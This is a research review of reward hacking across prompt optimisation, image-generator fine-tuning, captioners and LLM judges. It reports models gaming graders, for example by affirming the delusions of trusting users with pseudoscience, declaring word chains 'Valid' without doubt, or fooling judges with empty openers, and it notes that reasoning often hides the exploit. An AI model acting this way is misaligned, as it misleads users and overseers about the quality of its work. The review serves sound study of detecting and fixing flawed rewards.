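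Biddulph and Carroll optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite them. They also trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the same proxy rewards.

### How often the text reveals the exploit

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of hacking. For cases in which a model had hacked, Biddulph and Carroll asked GPT-5 to judge whether the system prompt (for GEPA) or the model's reasoning (for reinforcement learning) described the exploit. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the exploit more reliably than the reasoning did in all three tasks.

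The gap was widest for word chains. The best-scoring prompt told the model to state "Valid" confidently for each connection and never to express doubt. When Biddulph and Carroll asked the rewriting model to look for exploits, the prompts of models that frequently hacked the grader described the exploit in 93% of cases. Without that request, they described it in 32% of cases, based on a single run. The reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning described it in 1% of cases.

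In the sycophancy task, the trained models that hacked most often described the exploit in their reasoning in 45% of cases. This figure depends heavily on the judge, and a check with Claude Opus 5 suggested about 75%, though the prompts would still describe the exploit more often. In a sample from all three tasks, the two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning texts but only 4% of the prompts, because a model's reasoning often leaves its motive unclear. For example, a model may note that a user trusts AI and then agree with the user, without connecting the two.

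In the multiple-choice task, 95% of GEPA's prompts described the exploit. The gap was smaller there because Qwen often mentioned the hints in its reasoning even before training.

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that they expected to favour prompts over reasoning, namely those a model can carry out without any written reasoning. They expect prompts and reasoning to be about equally revealing for complicated exploits, such as cheating on a programming task.

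Asking the rewriting models to look for exploits also matters. They seemed reluctant to suggest hacking, so Biddulph and Carroll told them the environment was simulated and the results would help fix the reward. Without the request to look for exploits, only one run in the sycophancy task and one in the word-chain task produced hacking rates above 60%. Finding no exploit in the result of an ordinary prompt search is therefore only weak evidence that the grader is sound.

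A prompt can also describe an exploit that the model doesn't carry out. In one version of the multiple-choice task, the hint is an earlier answer attributed to the model, and the user asks it not to anchor on that answer. GEPA's prompts included an instruction to repeat the answer anyway, but Qwen often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction, the reward for one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

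### Removing the exploit from a sycophancy prompt

The highest-scoring sycophancy prompt, written by Gemini 3 Pro, first has the model classify the user as a "believer", who acts on AI advice without checking it, or a "skeptic", who consults doctors, managers or other experts. With a believer, the model should open with "Absolutely" or "Yes", never debunk the belief, and support it with quantum physics or parapsychology. With a skeptic, it should sympathise, explain that there is no credible evidence, and recommend a professional. This prompt received a proxy reward of 0.83 but a true reward of 0.46, and the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of trusting users.

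Biddulph and Carroll demonstrate the clean-up on a different sycophancy prompt, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and which earned a proxy reward of 0.73. They described the exploit to Gemini 3 Pro and had it delete every instruction that could cause the exploit. Gemini removed the signs for telling trusting users from sceptical ones. It also removed the section on affirming trusting users, which included instructions to call their experiences "scientifically, spiritually, and psychologically supported" and to suggest experiments they could try. The instructions for sceptical users remained and now applied to everyone.

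Across the prompts that Biddulph and Carroll cleaned, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the hacking rate fell. They give exact averages for word chains, where they also tried a clean-up with only a general definition of reward hacking:

| Word-chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Cleaned, with the exploit described | 0.492 | 24.7% |
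| Cleaned, with a general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The general definition had little effect because Gemini didn't classify instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as exploits. Its input didn't show that every user had asked for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Even when the exploit has been described, a clean-up removes only what someone has thought to look for. One cleaned word-chain prompt still contains advice to link words through "the" or "of", and it describes ordinary phrases such as "the car" as "acceptable and high-scoring". The users had asked for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond their individual words, so this looks like a second exploit, this time of a lenient judge. The true reward would probably not reveal it, because half of that reward comes from the same judge.

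The cleaned sycophancy prompt has a similar problem. It tells the model to answer "existential" questions by denying that there is scientific evidence and recommending a therapist. This suits the true reward, but that reward is also only a proxy for good answers, and Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that maximising it would be undesirable in practice.

### What a readable prompt can leave out

In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. The prompts therefore missed some of what it learned. Biddulph and Carroll tried to recover more by showing the rewriting model answers from the trained models. This raised the average word-chain reward by 0.18 but had no clear effect in the other tasks.

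Some exploits survived the clean-up, although they led to less frequent hacking than before. In the sycophancy task, one prompt kept an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID", and the model continued to support delusions with pseudoscience. In the multiple-choice task, a prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it more likely to copy the answer from the fake grading code. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice these odd instructions.

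A prompt may also leave out a habit that the model already has. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, users asked for a "ruthlessly critical eye" but didn't explicitly require a list of flaws. Qwen rarely criticised its own work whatever the system prompt, so GEPA's prompts didn't need an instruction against self-criticism. A developer who wants to know which habits a reward encourages may therefore need to start with a model that doesn't already have them.

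### Why these prompts are readable, and when they might not be

Searches that swap individual tokens keep any change that raises the score. The score does not favour grammatical prompts, and most strings of tokens are nonsense, so such searches have produced gibberish prompts for image generators. GEPA's candidates instead come from a language model that has learned to write for people. This model also finds strategies by reading answers and scores, so it tends to find ones it can put into words.

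The small number of candidates also makes gibberish unlikely, because each search picks the best of only a few dozen English prompts. Each of Biddulph and Carroll's searches had a budget of 1,000 scored answers. Comparing a new prompt with the old one takes 20 answers, and validating a successful prompt takes another 50, so a search could try fewer than 50 new prompts.

Training the rewriting model could make its prompts less readable. In a post about the study, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph writes that he doesn't expect illegible prompts from methods like GEPA unless someone specifically trains the rewriting model to produce them. But the post also suggests using reinforcement learning to improve that model. If the reward were only the score its prompts achieve, the training wouldn't reward readability, and the prompts could gradually drift away from ordinary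 English.

Repeated inspection could also make exploits harder to see. If a developer rejects every prompt that openly describes an exploit and lets the search continue, the surviving prompts will be those that cause hacking indirectly, as the list of jargon did. Cleaning a prompt once, after the search ends, avoids this selection.

Readers may also miss an exploit written in plain English. Wahi describes a commercial system that found defects and explained them, with an AI judge grading the explanations. A revised prompt told the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects didn't change. Instructions to use certain terms can easily look like sensible style advice, and only a separate measure of accuracy showed that the system hadn't improved.

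Readable prompts can also reveal ordinary overfitting. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, testing questions from Swiss law exams with a lenient AI judge and a strict one. Prompts optimised for the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores by 3.5 to 12.1 percentage points across four models. Prompts optimised for the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by only 1.0 to 5.8 points. These prompts contained narrow rules, such as how to treat the taxation of general partnerships, that would help with very few questions.

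Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the strict judge. But for three of the four models, the strict judge scored answers from prompts optimised for the lenient judge higher than answers from prompts optimised for the strict judge. A prompt fitted to one judge's quirks should score best with that judge, so the strict judge's prompts may instead have been fitted to the questions used in the search. Each combination of model and judge had only one search, so chance may also have contributed.

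Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark*, criticise GEPA's search for lacking transparency. The final prompt is readable, but it doesn't show why the search adopted each instruction or which problem the instruction was meant to solve. When they started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

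## Training image generators against a frozen scorer

People can't read an image generator's new weights the way they can read an optimised prompt, so they can judge the changes only by looking at the pictures. The new weights also affect pictures for prompts outside the training set.

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the highest average score:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\bigl[r(x,c)\bigr]$$

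$c$ is a prompt, $x$ is a picture the generator makes from it, and $r$ is the score from a frozen scorer. Some methods update the generator's weights using the scorer's gradient, and others use only the score.

### Passing the gradient back: ReFL and DRaFT

The scorer's gradient shows how the score changes with each pixel $x_i$. To train a generator, a program also calculates how each pixel changes with each of the generator's weights. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the pixels shows how changing a weight would affect the score:

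$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\theta}$$

Suppose a small increase in one weight brightens a pixel by 0.002, and the score rises by 0.05 per unit of that pixel's brightness. The pixel then contributes 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to the change in the score.

Passing the scorer's gradient back through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the methods take shortcuts. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture from there, and passes the gradient back through that single prediction. DRaFT, the method of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), runs all the steps but can limit the gradient to the last few.

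In one DRaFT run, the generator kept producing the same high-scoring image. The DRaFT paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disagrees, arguing that such a collapse follows from maximising the average score, whatever the reward. If one picture scores 0.90 and no other scores above 0.89, the generator with the highest average makes only that picture, even if every score is correct. This explains the loss of variety, but when a high-scoring picture looks bad, the scorer must have made an error or left something out.

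### Training on the score alone: DDPO and Flow-GRPO

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated noise removal as a series of decisions. At each step $t$, the generator has the prompt and a noisy picture $x_t$, and it picks a slightly less noisy picture $x_{t-1}$ at random from a range of possibilities. The scorer grades only the finished picture $x_0$. Their method, DDPO, then changes the weights in the direction

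$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Bigr]$$

This makes every choice that led to a high-scoring picture more probable. The formula uses only the generator's gradient, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number. Such methods are called policy-gradient methods.

Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev make no random choices after the starting noise, which leaves DDPO with no step probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO gets around this by adding randomness to each step during training, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, explain. For each prompt, it makes a group of pictures and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

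$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes pictures with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If four pictures score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their $A_i$ values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 give the same values. When all the pictures for a prompt are about equally good, a tiny error in the scorer can therefore change the generator as much as a real difference in quality would.

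### A number written above the turtles

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to match prompts using two other models. LLaVA, a vision-language model, wrote a short description of each picture, and BERTScore measured how similar the description was in meaning to the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. Before this training, the generator never managed to depict some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".

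Training made the pictures fit their prompts much better. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, although cartoon style wasn't part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals doing human activities appear mostly in illustrations, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling that number to the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA used CLIP's image encoder, which confuses written words with the things they name, and even this misspelled text fooled it. The generator learned the exploit without access to LLaVA's gradient.

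The team also rewarded small files and, in a separate run, large ones. File size can be measured exactly without a trained scorer, but it doesn't show whether the image contains the animal the prompt asked for. The generator made files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what remained. To make them larger, it added fine noise until it produced nothing else. On the project's website, Black and colleagues report that training eventually destroyed all meaningful content under every objective they tried.

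The good pictures in their paper come from a version of each generator that the team picked by hand, the last one saved before the generator began to deteriorate. So the results depend on people looking at the pictures and deciding when to stop. In another run, which used ImageReward as the reward, the predicted aesthetic rating for "four wolves in the park" dropped within 25,000 scored pictures, though the team didn't consider the drop severe.

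### Whether gradient access makes hacking easier

Hong and colleagues trace this claim to a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, which proposed it as a hypothesis about ReFL and DRaFT. The hypothesis is reasonable because the scorer's gradient includes the many small pixel changes that raise a score without depicting anything. A policy-gradient method uses only the relative scores of whole pictures, and it can reinforce only what the generator already produces by chance. Methods that use the scorer's gradient are also faster. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards sooner than reinforcement learning did, so it may simply reach the harmful stage earlier.

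*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison, training FLUX.1-dev both ways on the same frozen HPSv3 scorer. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench test how well pictures follow prompts, and UnifiedReward is an AI judge.

| Training | HPSv3 | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 | 3.297 |
| Imitating example pictures | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 | 3.306 |
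| HPSv3, with its gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 3.425 |
| HPSv3, policy gradient | 12.56 | 61.27 | 84.11 | 3.450 |

The gradient run improved FLUX.1-dev on every measure. Ma and colleagues describe the run as reward hacking and write that its results on the two prompt tests degraded significantly, but they are comparing it with their own method, FAIL, which scored 62.17 and 84.14 on those tests without using HPSv3.

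But the untrained generator may be too weak a baseline. FAIL begins by imitating 13,000 pictures from a stronger generator, and imitation alone reached 58.22 on UniGen-Bench. If the HPSv3 runs began this way, following the gradient added almost nothing to the UniGen-Bench score, while the HPSv3 score rose by about 3 points. The other two measures still improved, so the evidence for hacking would be mixed even then.

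The policy-gradient run did better on all four measures, which fits the hypothesis. But FAIL's policy-gradient recipe, unlike its gradient recipe, includes a KL penalty that keeps the generator near its starting point. The penalty could account for some of the difference.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The team trained a weaker reward model on the 13,000 example pictures and FLUX.1-dev's own attempts, and kept HPSv3 as a held-out measure. The HPSv3 score started at 8.71. After 50 steps, it had risen to 10.18 in the run that used the reward model's gradient and fallen to 8.03 in the run that used policy-gradient training. By step 400, the score in the first run had also dropped, to 8.90. The reward itself rose during training, so both runs look like overoptimisation, which appeared earlier in the run without access to the reward model's gradient.

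Other policy-gradient runs also show hacking. *GARDO* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO exploited HPSv2 when training FLUX.1-dev, adding unnecessary and even unwanted details. *DenseGRPO* (2026) rewards the generator for each step of noise removal instead of once for the finished picture. This improved skills such as counting but sometimes lowered image quality, and the paper suggests that more precise feedback may make it easier to overfit the reward. Precise feedback may therefore matter more than gradient access itself. Withholding the gradient slows the search and probably rules out some exploits, but the generator can still exploit a flawed scorer.

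### Training on CLIP similarity

Ba and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on several scorers, one at a time. Only the run on CLIP similarity collapsed. The predicted aesthetic rating of its images fell from 6.293 to 5.175. Its score on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Even on prompts with a single object, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.38.

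The team marks this run as a crash and lists no CLIP similarity for the generator. The generator may have learned to make meaningless pictures that CLIP scores highly, like the image that matched ten painting titles. Alternatively, training may have become unstable and lowered CLIP similarity along with everything else. Only the first would be reward hacking. The crash is good evidence that CLIP similarity was a poor training target in this set-up, but weaker evidence of how it failed.

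Gradient access can't be the whole explanation, because the same method raised the GenEval score to 0.70 with ImageReward and left it at 0.69 with HPSv2. With PickScore, itself a fine-tuned CLIP, the score fell only to 0.66.

The PickScore run is less dramatic but easier to interpret. PickScore rose from 22.03 to 22.72 and the predicted aesthetic rating from 6.56 to 6.92, but the GenEval score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and Ba and colleagues noticed distorted styles and colours in the pictures. Someone who checked only the first two scores would have missed these problems.

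### Four rewards and one set of defects

Hong and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of rewards, using reinforcement learning on Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator that builds a picture piece by piece much as a language model writes a text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
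- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers tracked eight measures during training, some of which had served as rewards in other runs. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic rating but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised those two scores but clearly lowered predicted preference, aesthetic rating and image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

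The pictures changed in ways that fit each reward. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours. Grounding DINO or ORM led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, where a detector can find them easily.

Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its measures began to collapse soon afterwards. If HPS fell with the other measures, the collapse was a breakdown of training and not reward hacking, which requires the score to rise. The earlier steps are better evidence of hacking because HPS rose while other measures fell.

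Under all four rewards, the pictures also had structural defects (artifacts), such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. On the team's 202 pairs of clean and damaged pictures, HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, and the aesthetic predictor did so 42% of the time. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS was indistinguishable from chance, while the aesthetic predictor seems to have slightly favored the damaged pictures.

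The detector and ORM failed in another way, by often giving both pictures the same score. Grounding DINO did so in 143 of the pairs and ORM in 149. A detector can still identify a bicycle as a bicycle when its wheel is bent. When Grounding DINO's scores differed, it scored the clean picture higher 46 times and the damaged one higher 13 times. ImageReward did best of the existing preference scorers, scoring the clean picture higher in 133 pairs.

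These results show that the scorers fail to discourage artifacts, but not that training on them creates more. Hong and colleagues also tracked ArtifactReward, a scorer they built to detect such defects, and found that scores on it did not meaningfully improve under any of the four rewards. This could mean either that training added new defects or that it left existing ones in place. The paper calls the artifacts an exploit, but the evidence doesn't support that unless a reward actually favours damaged pictures.

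The results on WISE make the label even harder to apply. WISE tests whether a generator can use general knowledge, for instance by drawing mooncakes when the prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o grades the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table also includes Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version that the team trained on the same rewards.

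| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Training the small generator on HPS raised its realism grade from 0.355 to 0.4515, and its grades for consistency and aesthetic quality also rose. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as a loss in the true objective, so if the WISE grades measure that objective, this run was not reward hacking.

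The larger generator, Janus-Pro-7B, got worse in realism and, slightly, in consistency after HPS training, while its aesthetic grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653. One would expect this from reward hacking with a scorer that favours attractive pictures. Its grades were better to begin with, so HPS training may have had less room to improve them and more room to lower them. Ba and colleagues make a similar argument about newer generators and CLIP.

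Both descriptions of the small generator can be right because they assume different goals. HPS training made the weak 1B model's pictures more appealing overall, at least according to GPT-4o, which may miss a duplicated hand in an otherwise attractive picture. But the object scores declined during training, so the model got worse at something users ask for, which is getting the right objects in the right places.

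### Full marks with most of the detail gone

Some rewards check a requirement that seems too concrete to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to put requested text into pictures, such as "diamond sale" on a jewellery shop window. A text-recognition program read each picture, and the reward measured how closely the text it found matched the requested words.

Flow-GRPO raised this score from 0.58 to 0.87 in 160 steps and to 0.95 in 400. It did so partly by making the text huge and turning it to face the viewer. In one picture, a map became a giant banner and everything on the map disappeared. The text-recognition program read slanted text poorly and gave only 0.50 to a picture whose slanted text people could read easily. Large, straight letters avoid that problem, and the reward doesn't depend on what they cover up.

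The team asked 21 people to pick the best picture in each of 20 sets. Each set had one picture from each of four generators: the untrained one, one trained with GDRO (the team's own method), and two versions trained with Flow-GRPO. The table gives each generator's share of the votes.

| Generator | Text score | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
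| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained generators | – | 13.8% | 7.1% |

In the vote on which generator's text was most accurate, 83% of votes were for a tie between the trained generators and only 2% were for the untrained one. The first stage of training therefore did improve the text, but it lowered image quality. A developer who cares mostly about legible signs might accept that. The later rise from 0.87 to 0.95 is harder to defend, because people saw little difference in accuracy while the pictures became much worse. The sample of 20 sets is small, but the loss in quality is large.

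Training on GenEval gave similar results. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.62 to 0.89, and the pictures became almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's grades for coherence and style fell, but its grade for matching the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45. A flat drawing can fully match a GenEval prompt because, as Wang and colleagues point out, these prompts only list objects and their attributes (for example, "a photo of a yellow dining table and a pink dog").

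*Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports that training on GenEval also raised CLIPScore, which the training didn't use, and concludes that the improvement wasn't due to reward hacking. PickScore fell modestly late in training. The rise in CLIPScore is decent evidence that the requested objects really appeared, but much weaker evidence that the images kept their detail, since CLIP similarity doesn't reward detail that the prompt leaves out.

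Generators can also exploit biases in preference scorers, which are meant to rate the whole picture. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) finds that training on PickScore tends to reduce image quality. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Kao, Huo and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

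Kao and colleagues believe that preference scorers put too much weight on bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and human subjects. The person in the snowball picture fits that explanation. The picture shows that replacing CLIP with a much newer scorer doesn't remove the problem, but it is one example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often HPSv3 training adds people to pictures.

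### How optimisation changes the people in a picture

A scorer can also favour some kinds of people over others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the gradients of several scorers to see how they would change the people in generated pictures. They adjusted the starting noise, not the generator's weights, so each experiment shows which way a scorer pushes a single picture.

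One set of prompts named the subject's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising for PickScore often removed clothing or produced sexualised poses. The share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous web app users, some of whom may well have preferred such pictures. If so, the scorer could be predicting those users' taste correctly and still be wrong for someone who wanted a picture of a woman with a phone.

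For race, the team used prompts that didn't mention it, such as "a photo of a doctor". They searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a doctor from a particular group, then optimised that noise for each scorer. The table shows what happened to 461 pictures whose subjects the classifier had initially labelled Black.

| Score to raise | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% |
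| ImageReward | 80.5% |
| CLIP similarity | 32.8% |
| Fine detail in the picture (control) | 10.4% |
| PickScore | 8.0% |

The control involves no trained scorer, so about 10% of the changes may come simply from altering the noise. When the program lowered HPS instead of raising it, 23.6% of these pictures changed to White. According to the classifier, raising ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and raising CLIP similarity turned more than 26%.

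The classifier compares each picture's CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of people who stated their own race and gender. An optimiser that exploits CLIP might therefore change a picture's category without visibly changing the person. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the published examples show visible changes and ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP, had nearly as strong an effect as HPS.

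The scorers also differ in how they grade existing pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the text was a negative word such as "dishonest". Training a generator against either score would tend to push it towards White subjects, whatever the prompt.

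The term "reward hacking" fits this awkwardly when the prompt mentions no race, because a White doctor matches "a photo of a doctor" as well as a Black doctor does. The damage becomes clear when a user tries to improve a picture and gets a different person, or when a developer counts who appears in thousands of pictures. Training a generator's weights on HPS or ImageReward could make such a shift permanent, since every update would use the same scores, but these experiments didn't measure how large the effect would be.

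## Text written to please reward models and AI judges

Developers can use CLIP similarity to train captioners, which turn pictures into text, as well as image generators. When they train a captioner, the picture stays fixed and the words change. Word order has little effect on CLIP similarity, so a caption can score well without being a proper sentence.

### Captioners trained on CLIP similarity

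The usual reward for captioning models, CIDEr, measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions of the same picture. The human captions mostly name the main objects, so a model trained on CIDEr learns to leave out other details. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) tried CLIPScore instead, which should favour details that distinguish one picture from others.

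Their captioner first learned to imitate the human captions in COCO and then trained on a reward. It wrote two captions for each picture, the first by always taking the most probable next word and the second by a wider search over several candidates. Training made the second caption more probable if it scored higher than the first, and less probable if it scored lower.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
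|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The last column shows how often CLIP, given only the caption, ranked the right test picture first. With human-written captions, it did so 29.5% of the time.

Training a captioner on CLIPScore alone ruined its grammar. One caption for a picture of an airport ended "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The captioner trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway", which is grammatical but leaves out the fog.

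The fall in CIDEr from 124.9 to 11.2 overstates the damage, because CIDEr doesn't count correct details that are missing from the human-written reference captions. The ranking results make the captions look better than they are, because CLIP does the ranking and the captioner was trained on CLIP's score. For a more independent measure, Cho and colleagues asked people to describe the backgrounds, objects and relations in 1,000 pictures, then measured what share of their words appeared in the captions. When CLIPScore replaced CIDEr as the reward, that share rose from 13.1% to 20.8% for backgrounds and from 23.1% to 26.4% for objects. The captions therefore probably contained more correct information, but this measure doesn't penalise stray words like "motion position area" either.

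To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues made spoiled copies of human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words at random. They then trained CLIP's text encoder further, together with a small network on top that learned to tell the originals from the spoiled copies. The network returns $g(c)$, its estimate of the probability that caption $c$ is grammatical, and the new reward for picture $I$ is

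$$R(I,c)=2\times\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c)$$

The ungrammatical captioner had gained about 0.1 in CLIPScore, which is worth 0.2 in this reward. If $g$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward drops by 0.8, so ungrammatical text now lowers the total. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

CLIPScore fell from 0.860 to 0.793 after the repair, which is a good sign if the junk had been inflating it. Ten annotators compared captions for 50 pictures. They preferred the repaired captioner's in 51.0% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained captioner's in 30.8%. They didn't see captions from the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone. The grammar network is also a frozen scorer, and it learned from only a few kinds of random damage, so a longer search might find bad sentences that it accepts. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024)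 still included grammar measures when it later compared CLIPScore with other rewards.

### Openers that judges accepted as answers

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. When the model's answers are too varied for a simple program to check, an AI judge compares each one with the reference answer and replies yes or no. This comparison should be easy, since the judge is given the correct answer.

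*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

The team then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contains an answer, so any judgment that one is correct is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate, its highest rate for any one response on any one test set, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers,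 measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

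GPT-o1 and Claude 4 had far lower rates than the two large open models, though Qwen2.5-7B, which is also open, did about as well as Claude 4. Some individual cases were much worse than the averages. Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of school competition problems. The worst case matters more than the average because an optimiser needs only one response that works.

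Agreement with human graders did not show which judges would accept empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Agreement was measured on 500 ordinary attempts at the problems, so a developer can learn little from it about how a judge treats an empty response such as a lone colon.

Perhaps a capable model accepts a lone colon as a correct response because it solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and doesn't properly check the response. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and gave the judge only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. The explanation would also fit the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K, from 12.8% to 87.6%, when the judge reasoned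 step by step and the team took a vote over five verdicts. It can't explain every result, since removing the question from a set of more open-ended problems only lowered the larger model's rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by training a judge on examples of it. They started with an existing set of 160,000 answers already labelled right or wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled these fragments as wrong. A typical fragment is a plan to find two sets and then their intersection, with no work beyond that. None of the fragments matched any of the ten test responses. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, which accepted almost none of the empty responses.

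The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, started from the same Qwen2.5-7B and trained on only the 160,000 labelled answers, which already cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the rates that were still high, such as the rate for a blank space on the open-ended problems, which fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. Testing ten fixed responses also can't show what a model would find by training against the repaired judge for thousands of steps.

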